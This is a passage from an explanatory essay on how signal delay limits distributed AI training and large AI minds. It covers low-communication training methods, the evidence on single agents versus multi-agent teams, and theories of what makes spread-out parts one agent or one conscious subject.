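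In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked large data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with fiber that carries only AI traffic, so that they could train and run models as one system. The sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them through fiber. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the largest training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year.

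### Synchronizing less often

Sites with slow links can exchange results less often. The best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), works in rounds. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023.

1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
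4. The sites average these changes and use the result as a gradient for one larger "outer" step. This step has momentum, meaning that it continues partly in the direction of earlier outer steps.
5. All sites adopt the new parameters and begin another round.

The outer step produces much better models than just averaging the parameters. If a round lasts 24 steps, the sites send one twenty-fourth as much data as in ordinary data parallelism, but they still send it all at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by dividing the parameters into fragments and synchronizing them in turn. Each site also keeps training while a fragment is in transit, and merges in the synchronized values when they arrive a few steps later.

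These versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects a fragment from whichever copies are ready, waiting briefly for others if there is time to spare. It merges the fragments, giving more weight to copies that have processed more data, and sends the result back. If a copy breaks down, the others keep training and it can rejoin later. The paper compares this with the CAP theorem, because the method accepts some disagreement among the copies so that training can continue through failures.

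In the main experiments, the parameters were split into 24 fragments, and each fragment synchronized once every 24 steps. The table compares Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight copies of the model, with ordinary data parallelism. The bandwidth and failure figures come from simulations, and the accuracy figures come from models the team trained.

| Measure | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
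| Bandwidth needed to keep chips busy 95% of the time | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps |
| Text accuracy, 5 billion parameters | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Image accuracy, 5 billion parameters | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Text accuracy, 9 billion parameters | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Image accuracy, 9 billion parameters | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| Useful work when 1.2 million chips each fail about once a year | 58% | 88% |

The bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters, trained across eight data centers with one-second training steps. Synchronizing less often and continuing to train during transfers cut the required bandwidth about 60-fold, to 3.3 gigabits per second. Shortening each transmitted number from 16 bits to 4 cut it by another factor of four. In a separate test, 4-bit compression raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent, but 2-bit compression raised it by 32 percent.

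Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training was about as fast as Decoupled DiLoCo in a single data center, and more than 20 times faster than data parallelism on the same network. At 5 gigabits per second, one full gradient would have taken 38 seconds to send. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

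The method also tolerates far more delay than distances on Earth would cause. In the experiments, merged fragments could arrive two steps late. If each step takes a second and limited bandwidth adds almost no delay, a signal could travel 200,000 kilometers through fiber in each direction without holding up the training. That is ten times the greatest distance between two places on Earth.

More copies can reduce quality. In a 2-billion-parameter model, image accuracy fell from 37.6 percent with eight copies to 33.6 percent with 16, though text accuracy hardly changed. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce this loss. Their largest comparison with data parallelism used a 9-billion-parameter model, thousands of times smaller than the one in the 23-site plan, so the results don't establish that the method would work as well at that scale.

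### When copies drift apart

Between synchronizations, the copies have slightly different parameters. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) shows in simulation how such differences can build up. Four sites trained a tiny network of 22,000 parameters and sent their changes to a central hub, which returned an update compressed to 4 bits per number. The hub kept the exact update while the sites used the compressed one, so the sites' parameters diverged from the hub's. The network's error was 1.8 percent higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86 percent higher after 640.

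Having the hub apply the same compressed update as the sites eliminated the penalty, even after 640 rounds. In this experiment, the drift came from a mismatch in how the hub and the sites recorded the same change, not from signal delay.

Random transmission errors are harder to fix, because each site receives different ones. When the format left some bits lightly protected, the penalty reached 29 percent after 640 rounds. It fell to about 1 percent when the hub sent every site an exact copy of the parameters every ten rounds. Long outages that made each site miss about a quarter of the rounds raised the error by 16 percent.

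Some drift between copies of the model may be acceptable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization with partial mixing, which keeps the copies similar but not identical. The chips spend less time waiting, and a delayed or failed message does less damage. In tests on models with up to about a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's, and in some cases nearly the same, according to the paper's conference abstract.

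### Data centers in orbit

Several companies plan to put AI chips in space, where sunlight is plentiful. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes the design for Google's Project Suncatcher, a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, connected by beams of light. The satellites would fly close together to allow high bandwidth and low latency.

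Light crosses the 2-kilometer cluster in about 7 microseconds, a delay that hardly matters for training. The close spacing helps more with bandwidth, because a beam spreads as it travels and a distant receiver catches less of it. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) reports that Google's equipment carried 1.6 terabits per second for each pair of transceivers in a laboratory test. One such link would take 10 seconds to send the 2-terabyte gradient. The paper proposes putting all the chips on a single satellite instead, where half-meter copper cables could carry 800 gigabits per second.

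Later plans also include much wider networks. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) describes SpaceX's proposal for large constellations of orbiting data centers. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) suggests having satellites in close formation do the heavy computing, while scattered satellites in low orbit connect users to them and handle smaller jobs nearby. A signal passed along a chain of satellites in low orbit would take at least 73 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth, compared with 100 through fiber.

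### The first limit at each distance

For chips that share layers inside a rack, most of the delay comes from the chips and switches. Between sites that use data parallelism, whether bandwidth or distance causes more delay depends on the link's bandwidth and length. The table gives the bandwidth at which sending the 2-terabyte gradient takes as long as the signal's one-way trip. Distance causes more of the delay only on links with higher bandwidth than this.

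| Distance | One-way travel time | Share of a 10-second step | Link speed at which the two delays are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km, within a campus | 5 µs | 0.00005% | 3.2 million Tbps |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 0.05% | 3,200 Tbps |
| 20,000 km, halfway around the Earth | 0.1 s | 1% | 160 Tbps |
| The Moon | 1.3 s | 13% | 12.5 Tbps |
| Mars at its closest | 3 min | 18 steps | 0.09 Tbps |

Within a campus or across a continent, bandwidth therefore limits training before distance does, unless the builders install thousands of terabits per second. Even then, the signal's travel time would take up a tiny share of each training step. On a link halfway around the world with the capacity of the MAREA cable, travel time would be longer than the time needed to send the data, but it would still be only 1 percent of a step each way. Distance seriously slows ordinary data parallelism only beyond the Earth.

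DiLoCo allows the sites to be farther apart. If each step takes 10 seconds and results may arrive two steps late, the sites could be almost 3 million kilometers apart, about eight times the distance to the Moon, as long as the link could send each fragment quickly. Data centers on Earth and Mars could train one model this way without pausing only if the method worked with results at least 37 steps late, even when the planets were closest.

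## Whether a loosely connected system can do less than a unified one

Signal delay limits how wide a single mind can be at a given speed. It limits intelligence only if a group of separate minds can do less than one integrated mind with the same resources. If a group does just as well, then once a mind reaches the coherent diameter, builders can add more minds instead of enlarging it.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

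In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, together they must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals can't.

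Each form of superintelligence is best at different tasks, but Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually lead to the others. A collective could therefore do indirectly whatever a quality superintelligence can do, by building one. Signal delay would block this route only if the new mind had to be too large for signals to cross it quickly enough.

The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast single mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. A group needs tasks that can be divided into parts, usually has to communicate more, and can't finish any one part as quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together might find it only a little sooner than one person would.

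The one counterexample in the post is that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. The post's response is that a single fast system could use different approaches at different times. But that system would need room for everything the group knows, and a very fast one might lack it because faster minds must be smaller.

### One agent against a team

Researchers can now test such claims on AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent.

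They tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members worked alone and a final step joined their answers. A centralized team had a coordinator, a decentralized team discussed the task as equals, and a hybrid team combined the two. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team compared with a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
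| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3 percent. Teams did well in finance because one agent could read company filings while others studied regulation and operations. The Minecraft tasks were mostly short chains of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every member could already see it. The team also spent much of its budget on messages.

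Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already scored above 45 percent. This rule held in 15 of 16 comparisons on the software and command-line benchmarks. But Kim and colleagues call the underlying statistical effect a directional pattern rather than a confirmed result, because the data come from only six benchmarks.

They also mixed different models in one team to test whether diversity of knowledge helps. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams of equals scored 2 points higher.

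### Later evidence against teams

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts. When the systems used equal numbers of thinking tokens, a single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every token budget except the smallest.

The explanation comes from information theory. An agent writes a message from its context, which is all the text it has to work with, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. A single agent that uses its whole context perfectly will therefore do at least as well as one that sees only messages written from that context. This result would hold even if messages arrived instantly.

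Many earlier reports of successful teams compared them with a single attempt by one agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average when the comparison used repeated attempts or a matched budget. In one of those studies, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 percent, and a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate 74.7 percent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant advantage for a team with a planner and a critic, although it tested only one small model.

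### When dividing the work helps

Tran and Kiela's theorem assumes perfect use of context, but real models often make more mistakes as their context fills. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh these mistakes against the information lost when one agent hands its work to another. In their example, an agent checks a list of transactions, and its error rate rises from about 1 percent on the first to 5 percent by the 22nd and 19 percent by the 100th. Each handoff to a fresh agent adds a 2 percent risk of failure. With these invented figures, a single agent would check 100 transactions without error about once in 50,000 attempts, while a chain of 20 agents, each checking five, would succeed about 16 percent of the time.

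Anchan and Sen then ran a real version of the task. They predicted from separate measurements that handoffs would start to help at about ten transactions, and the divided system did perform better at 20, 50 and 100. They also describe a system by Meyerson and colleagues that completed a million-step puzzle without error by giving each step to fresh agents that voted on the next move. The puzzle was entirely sequential, so sequential work doesn't always favor a single agent. A team can do well if each step needs only a short summary of the previous ones.

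Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested newer models on 12 tasks, such as speeding up chip code and formalizing mathematics. Agents had up to 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. One experiment, on a machine-learning task, comes close to testing the reading group's claim. A single agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes and worked for 6 hours each, also 12 hours in total, raised the average by 5.4 points.

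Doubling a mind's speed would help it about as much as the extra 6 hours helped the single agent. A computer twice as fast could still match the pair by running the two agents in turn, but it would then be hosting a team. The pair's advantage came from pursuing two lines of work with separate contexts, which doesn't require separate hardware.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of using 100 agents. Ten teams of ten, which shared notes only within each team, beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one, by 8 to 30 percent. A simple formula explains much of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts is

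μ + σ*a*<sub>*N*</sub>

where *a*<sub>*N*</sub> is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On the same machine-learning task, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A team of 100 gets only one attempt and can't benefit from picking the luckiest.

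Members of a large team also tend to copy one another until they all pursue the same solution. A more loosely connected system can therefore do better than a tightly connected one. This result depends on a reliable way to score attempts. The evidence on very large teams is also limited, because Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten, and the largest teams' shared forum listed only new and unread posts.

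With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams gained little on tasks that were easy for the model but still clearly beat lone agents on hard ones. This fits the tendency Kim and colleagues found.

### Losses from delay and from other causes

None of these experiments put the agents at different distances from one another, but several measured how teams lose time or accuracy.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, timed teams of up to five agents on programming tasks. When each agent had fixed assignments, the slowest one typically finished 2.64 seconds after the average. When agents could choose their own tasks, the gap was 1.42 seconds. These gaps were 14 to 26 times as long as a signal takes to travel halfway around the Earth through fiber.

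Adding a manager can increase waiting. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 on one task, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it.

Duplicated and conflicting work is a separate problem. In the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, agents that chose their own tasks sometimes edited the same file at once and erased each other's changes. Teams of these agents failed a median of 19 tests while working, compared with 4 for teams with fixed assignments, and typically took longer than a single agent. Slow messages can make such conflicts more common, as they do in databases. In this experiment, though, agents acted on old information mainly because each was busy with its own work, and assigning tasks in advance prevented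 the conflicts.

Messages also omit much of what an agent has worked out. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas the list of numbers passed between a large model's layers can take 160,000. Much of that list may be redundant, but the chips running one model still exchange far more detail than agents that write to each other. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents could share their internal numbers directly, which would also save the time spent writing and reading text.

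Even simple facts can get lost when they are spread across a group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested groups in which each agent held only part of the evidence, so the agents had to pool it to find the answer. Agents that debated did worse than random guessing among the four choices, and worse than agents that received irrelevant messages instead of their teammates' real ones.

The evidence on errors that pass from one agent to another is less clear. One of Kim and colleagues' measures, based on the extra work that failures caused, showed independent teams amplifying errors 17-fold and centralized teams about 4-fold. But the share of tasks that ended in failure rose only 1.1- to 1.3-fold. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

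At present speeds, distance would add little to these losses. Centralized teams in the study by Kim and colleagues took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. If every turn had required a round trip halfway around the world, signal travel would have added less than six seconds per task.

### What this means for forecasts of AI

Some people think that many fast, compact minds would make a single giant mind unnecessary. Robin Hanson's comparison of a Jupiter brain with many one-gram minds gives this view some support, as do the million-step puzzle and the results from small teams. If this view is right, signal delay barely limits how far AI could surpass people, because developers can keep adding copies that each fit in a rack or a building.

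Teams could also become much faster before distance mattered. In one run by Wang and colleagues, most of a team's members adopted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. If agents worked 1,000 times faster, the same exchange would take 0.6 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel 120,000 kilometers through fiber. If they worked a million times faster, a signal could travel only 120 kilometers during the exchange.

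More copies help only if they contribute something new. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for how many members of a team add independent evidence. One of its parameters shows whether adding agents still helps or the team has reached a fixed limit.

The opposing view is that some problems need more knowledge in one place than separate agents can exchange. Suppose three agents each know one digit, 0 or 1, and the answer is whether the sum is odd. Knowing only two digits gives no information about the answer. Agents that know which digits matter can easily share them. But if each agent has a million facts and no one knows which three, one from each agent, belong together, there are 10<sup>18</sup> possible combinations. Computers can copy three million facts almost instantly, but an agent must still take them all in and notice the connection.

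Human science may have a similar problem. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and argued that scientists can't absorb most of one another's work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One said that experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had become much harder within a few years. The decline fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence that science needs larger minds.

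Even if some problems need a larger mind, signal delay matters only if that mind must be very large. Xiaomi's trillion-parameter model runs on one server, so a model 1,000 times as large would need about 1,000 servers, which would fit in one building. If each token required 200 exchanges between chips, as in the earlier 100-layer example, and each exchange crossed 300 meters of fiber, the delay in the fiber would still allow more than 3,000 tokens a second. Switches and memory would slow the model much more. Forecasts of AI progress over the next several increases in scale can therefore ignore the speed of light, whether or not some problems need a larger mind.

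The outside world may slow progress sooner. Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to wait years to learn a treatment's long-term effects. This limit applies equally to a single mind and a group.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Most of these experiments compare one copy of a model with several copies of the same model, so they don't show whether many small minds can replace a larger one. Wang and colleagues came closer by comparing teams of a 27-billion-parameter model with the stronger GPT-5.6-sol at equal cost. The teams won on four of eight tasks. On a formal mathematics task, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team of ten. But the price of five such agents would buy eight teams, and the best team scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of the five agents. Researchers could repeat this with wider gaps between the models. If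 the small agents still failed at some tasks no matter how many worked on them, that would support the case for a larger mind.

A more direct test would divide the evidence for a problem among several agents without telling them which pieces belonged together. Researchers could compare these agents with a single model that had all the evidence and the same total computing power, varying message size and delay separately. If larger messages closed the gap in performance, the agents would mainly need a better way to communicate. If the gap remained even with large, instant messages, the problem would need an integrated mind. Signal delay would limit such a mind only if single models kept their advantage as they grew, until their parts were too far apart to exchange results in time.

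## What makes spread-out parts one mind

On December 24, 1814, British and American diplomats signed a treaty to end the War of 1812. According to Library of America's *From The War of 1812* (2014), the treaty didn't reach New York until February 11, and fighting went on until the end of that month. In January, a British army that had not heard the news attacked New Orleans. The National Constitution Center's *America's "forgotten war" ended on this day, and few people knew* (2022) adds that many Americans learned of the treaty and the battle at the same time.

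For several weeks, Britain was making peace in one place and fighting a war in another. Because of communication delay, it had lost its unity of action, meaning that its parts no longer followed one set of goals and plans. We can see this without deciding whether Britain was conscious.

Unity of experience means there is one conscious subject. Someone who sees a dog and hears it bark has a single experience of both. If one person sees the dog and another hears it, nobody has that combined experience, however well the two cooperate. Delay affects the two kinds of unity differently.

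### Acting as one agent

An agent acts as one only if the goals and rules relevant to a decision are available together when it decides. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, show that this can fail even when distance is not the cause. A language model works from the text in its context, where its software can add information from outside memory. Suppose an agent books travel under a spending limit and a privacy rule, and its software loads the limit on even-numbered steps and the privacy rule on odd-numbered ones. The agent can state either rule correctly when asked. But it never has both rules when it acts, so it may save money by sending a passport number to a cheap website that protects data poorly.

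Perrier and Bennett propose two scores, calculated from a log of the agent's steps. The first is how often every rule appears at least once in a recent stretch of steps. The second is how often that stretch includes a single step with all the rules present. The travel agent would score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second. Older kinds of AI agent avoid this problem because they consult their stored beliefs, goals and plans together whenever they act.

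With distance, parts of a system must either wait longer to collect the rules or risk acting on an out-of-date local copy, but this doesn't set a maximum size. A very wide system can be one agent if its shared goals change slowly compared with the time its messages take.

Schneider (2024) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that AI systems, cloud services, connected devices and their human users will form planet-wide networks that develop goals and behave like agents. Signals can cross the planet faster than a person can read a message, so delay would do little to stop such a network from acting as one agent. Conflicts among the companies that own its parts might stop it, however.

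### Chord and Arpeggio

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, has derived a limit on how large a system can be and still have unified experience. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* treats a moment of experience as a set of ingredients, each a physical fact about the system, such as a pattern of activity in one brain region. The moment spans an integration window of length θ. Bennett compares two possible requirements for unity, named after ways of playing notes.

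- **Arpeggio:** Each ingredient is true at some time during the window, but they need not all be true at once.
- **Chord:** At some instant during the window, all the ingredients are true together. The places that hold them also exchange signals in both directions before the window ends.

Three lamps that flash in turn satisfy Arpeggio but not Chord, because no two are ever lit together. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (Bennett, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an experience needs more parts active together than a machine can run at once, the machine can satisfy Arpeggio by running them in turn but can never satisfy Chord.

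Only Chord limits size. If two sites must exchange signals both ways within θ, and signals travel at speed *v*, the sites can be at most *v*θ/2 apart. If the most distant sites are connected through *h* links of this kind, the width *D* of the whole system is at most *hv*θ/2. Bennett writes this as

*D* ≤ κ*v*θ

where κ is *h*/2. When every site exchanges signals with a central hub, the farthest sites are two links apart and κ is 1. When every site exchanges signals directly with every other, κ is 1/2. This is the size rule *d* ≤ *vT* with an added factor for the pattern of connections.

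In Bennett's example, θ is 20 milliseconds and *v* is 10 m/s, so the limit is 20 centimeters with a hub and 10 centimeters with all-to-all exchange. A human brain, at about 15 centimeters, is within the first limit but exceeds the second. At 2 m/s, a mid-range speed for cortical axons, the limits would be 4 and 2 centimeters, and a brain would exceed both.

Other patterns of connection make the limit much looser. Suppose 101 sites form a chain, and each exchanges signals only with its neighbors. The ends are 100 links apart, so κ is 50 and the chain can be 10 meters long. A signal would take one second, or 50 windows, to travel from end to end, yet the chain would still satisfy the bound. The bound therefore limits size only when combined with a theory of which parts must exchange signals directly.

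Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, avoids this loophole by requiring that signals make a round trip between every pair of essential parts within a time window. In his account, the essential parts and the length of the window depend on the theory of consciousness. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds and signals at light speed, he puts the maximum size at 10,000 to 100,000 kilometers. A larger system would lose its unity by "timeout," even though every part still worked.

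Bennett also simulated the break-up of a moment. He placed 10 to 80 sites around a circle and gave each message a small random delay, averaging up to 2 percent of the window. A moment counted as unified only if every required exchange finished in time. Half of the moments failed when the width reached 0.86 to 1.00 times *v*θ with a hub, and 0.41 to 0.50 times *v*θ with all-to-all exchange. These values are close to the theoretical limits of 1 and 1/2, so small random delays don't change the limits much. The simulation can't show that experience breaks up at these widths, because Bennett built the requirement for timely exchange into the model.

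### Ant colonies, human groups and AI in the cloud

Ants carry information by walking, at roughly a centimeter per second, so a message takes about 17 minutes to cross a colony 10 meters wide. If the ingredients of a colony's experience were events in ants' nervous systems, which last milliseconds, the colony would fail Chord by a wide margin. Slower ingredients, such as scent trails that last for hours, would allow a width of about 100 meters. Bennett's abstract lists ant colonies as ruled out under Chord, but in the main text he rules them out only for fast ingredients. He adds that a colony with slow ones would still have to meet Chord's other demands and have the kind of self that his wider theory requires.

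Conversation is too slow to make a human group one mind. A conversational turn takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, while Bennett assumes that the window for human experience is tens of milliseconds. He concludes that each person has separate experiences and that groups only coordinate from one moment to the next. A person with a brain implant connected to a nearby computer is a borderline case. If a round trip through the implant took 10 milliseconds, it would fit within a window of 20 to 50 milliseconds.

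A language model in a data center easily meets the size limit. In 20 milliseconds, light travels 4,000 kilometers through fiber, and the building may be only 100 meters wide. Bennett argues that such a model still fails Chord, because the hardware updates only a fraction of the model's numbers at any tick of the clock, so the parts that contribute to a moment may never all be active together. The first version of *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, from February 2026, suggested that this might rule out consciousness in "AI on contemporary hardware." The March version says only that Chord constrains cloud-hosted AI in this way. Bennett also concedes that real machines are not perfectly sequential, and that it isn't clear which scale of simultaneous activity matters.

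### Why stored data weakens the verdict on AI

Another of Bennett's results counts against this verdict. Bennett proves that if every ingredient stays true from when it first appears until the end of the window, Arpeggio's requirement guarantees that all the ingredients are true at the same instant once the last one has appeared. The three lamps, for example, would all be lit together if each stayed lit after coming on.

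Computer memory holds a value until something overwrites it. A language model, for example, keeps the stored results of earlier tokens throughout its answer. If the ingredients are stored values, they can all be true at once even on a computer with a single processor. Perrier and Bennett count a rule as active as long as its words are in the model's context, so by their definition many rules can be active at once.

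Bennett's theorem about machines with limited activity uses a different definition. It counts only facts of the form "this part is active now," which stop being true when another part takes over, so stored data can't help satisfy it. The conclusion about cloud AI therefore depends on counting activity and excluding stored states.

Brains would have trouble meeting the same standard. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and the impulses that contribute to one experience do not all happen in the same millisecond. When Bennett applies his bound to the brain, he counts membrane voltages and other states that persist for 10 to 100 milliseconds. A fair comparison would also count the persistent states in computers.

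Chord also requires two-way exchange, which stored values don't provide by themselves. Because a language model runs its layers in order, the late ones can influence the early ones only through the next token. A two-way exchange therefore takes about as long as writing one token. The lightly loaded Vera Rubin rack writes 160.9 tokens a second, so an exchange takes about 6 milliseconds, well within a 20-millisecond window. When the rack serves many users, its speed drops to 31.9 tokens a second and an exchange takes about 31 milliseconds, which is too slow. If any two-way influence is enough, the same model could pass the timing test when few people were using it and fail when many were. Bennett might object that one token carries too little information back, but his bound doesn't include a minimum amount.

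### Whether experience has an exact moment

Bennett supports Chord with evidence from brains. In experiments where a second image can prevent people from noticing the first, distant brain areas briefly synchronize when people do notice it, even though local activity is similar when they don't. When a magnetic pulse stimulates the brain during deep sleep, the response is strong but stays local, while in waking people it spreads. These findings suggest that consciousness depends on communication between regions. They don't show that everything in an experience must be true at one instant, since regions that exchange signals over a tenth of a second could produce the same results. Bennett calls Chord a working hypothesis that later evidence could overturn.

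In *Time and the observer*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) reject the assumption that an experience happens at an exact moment. They criticize the idea of a place in the brain where everything comes together for a subject to observe, which they call the Cartesian Theater. In their Multiple Drafts model, the brain identifies different features of the world at different places and times. It continuously revises its interpretations, and no final version marks the moment of experience.

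Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss an illusion in which an experimenter flashes a red spot and then a green one nearby, and people report seeing a single spot that moves and turns green partway across. The brain has no information about the green spot until the second flash. Perhaps it delays the experience until it has filled in the change, or perhaps people first experience two separate spots and the brain revises the memory almost at once. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that no fact about the brain makes one description right and the other wrong. Dennett also compared the brain to the British Empire in the War of 1812. Historians can date when each official learned of the treaty that ended the war, but there was no exact moment when the Empire as a whole learned of it.

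Chord requires a special instant, though not a special place in the brain. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, this requirement has no basis, and we should not expect a sharp maximum size for a mind. A wider mind would just have a longer period in which the timing of its experiences was unsettled. On their view, delay could still divide a mind gradually, as its parts came to guide speech and action without influencing one another.

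### Slow minds

Another reply accepts that experience needs exchange within a window but says that a larger mind can have a longer window. This is the point of Suber's imaginary knob, which slows every process in a brain. Bennett answers that nobody may choose the window freely. It must be long enough for signals to cross the system. If the ingredients have to persist until the last of them appears, it must also be no longer than the time τ for which they last:

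*D*/(κ*v*) ≤ θ ≤ τ

This answer works if only the window gets longer. If a brain's states last 50 milliseconds, a one-second window would include many that had ended before others began. But if the whole mind runs 1,000 times more slowly, its states also last 1,000 times longer. Bennett argues that long windows usually require coarser ingredients, and so a different experience. A uniformly slowed mind would have the same ingredients in the same order, so this objection doesn't apply to it. A swarm with a radius of one parsec and a central hub would need ingredients that lasted about six and a half years, and computer memory can hold data that long.

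Current AI already tolerates much longer interruptions than signal delay would cause. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that a language model computes in separate steps and that its operators can pause it between them. An animal can't pause its brain like this because it has to keep responding to its surroundings, but a model that waits an hour between tokens can still write the same text. Whether the pause would interrupt an experience, if the model had one, depends on the theory of consciousness. The paper also considers that our usual words for the flow of experience might not apply to such a system at all.

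### Integrated information and the right time scale

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a way to calculate the window. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Researchers can calculate Φ for small systems at different scales, for example by treating each millisecond or each tenth of a second as one step. According to the theory, a system is conscious at the scale where Φ is highest. Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, showed that in some small model systems this scale is coarser than the finest one available.

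The theory also rules out overlapping conscious systems. If a region has a higher Φ than the larger system that contains it, the region may be conscious but the larger system isn't. In a swarm whose machines exchange data with their neighbors every millisecond and with the far side once a year, the frequent local exchange would probably give single regions a higher Φ than the whole. The swarm would then contain many conscious subjects, even if it followed one plan. But if every part and every message slowed down equally, Φ would be the same at the slower timescale, which is consistent with the slow-mind reply.

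Tononi and other supporters of integrated information theory expect ordinary computers to have almost no integrated information, whatever program they run, because of how their circuits influence one another. If they are right, the distance between the chips running a present-day language model would make little difference, since the system would have almost no integrated information even if the chips were close together. These conclusions rest on judgments about how the circuits are wired, because calculating Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, is impractical for anything as large as a brain or a data center.

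### Whether a nation could be conscious

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that, on a materialist view, a conscious being's parts need not be physically connected. Materialists hold that consciousness depends only on physical things and how they are organized. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent aliens whose brains are spread among limbs that can detach and keep communicating by light. If such an alien behaved as intelligently as a person, a materialist would have little reason to deny it consciousness just because of the gaps between its parts. The United States also has parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself, responds to threats and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel concludes that most materialists lack a good reason to treat it differently from the aliens.

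Schwitzgebel's argument is a challenge to materialists rather than direct evidence of a national mind. Some would reply that the country's intelligence belongs to its citizens. Integrated information theory would not count the country as conscious if each citizen's Φ were higher than the country's. Schwitzgebel finds this rule against overlapping minds poorly motivated.

Under Chord, the country does not count as one mind because people take too long to respond to one another. Distance adds little to the delay, since light in fiber crosses the continental United States in less than 25 milliseconds. Under Arpeggio, slow responses do not rule out a nation, but Bennett thinks Arpeggio is far too permissive. Without further conditions, it would allow rivers and old rocks to be conscious, because nearly any set of ingredients will occur over a long enough period.

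### Evidence from split brains

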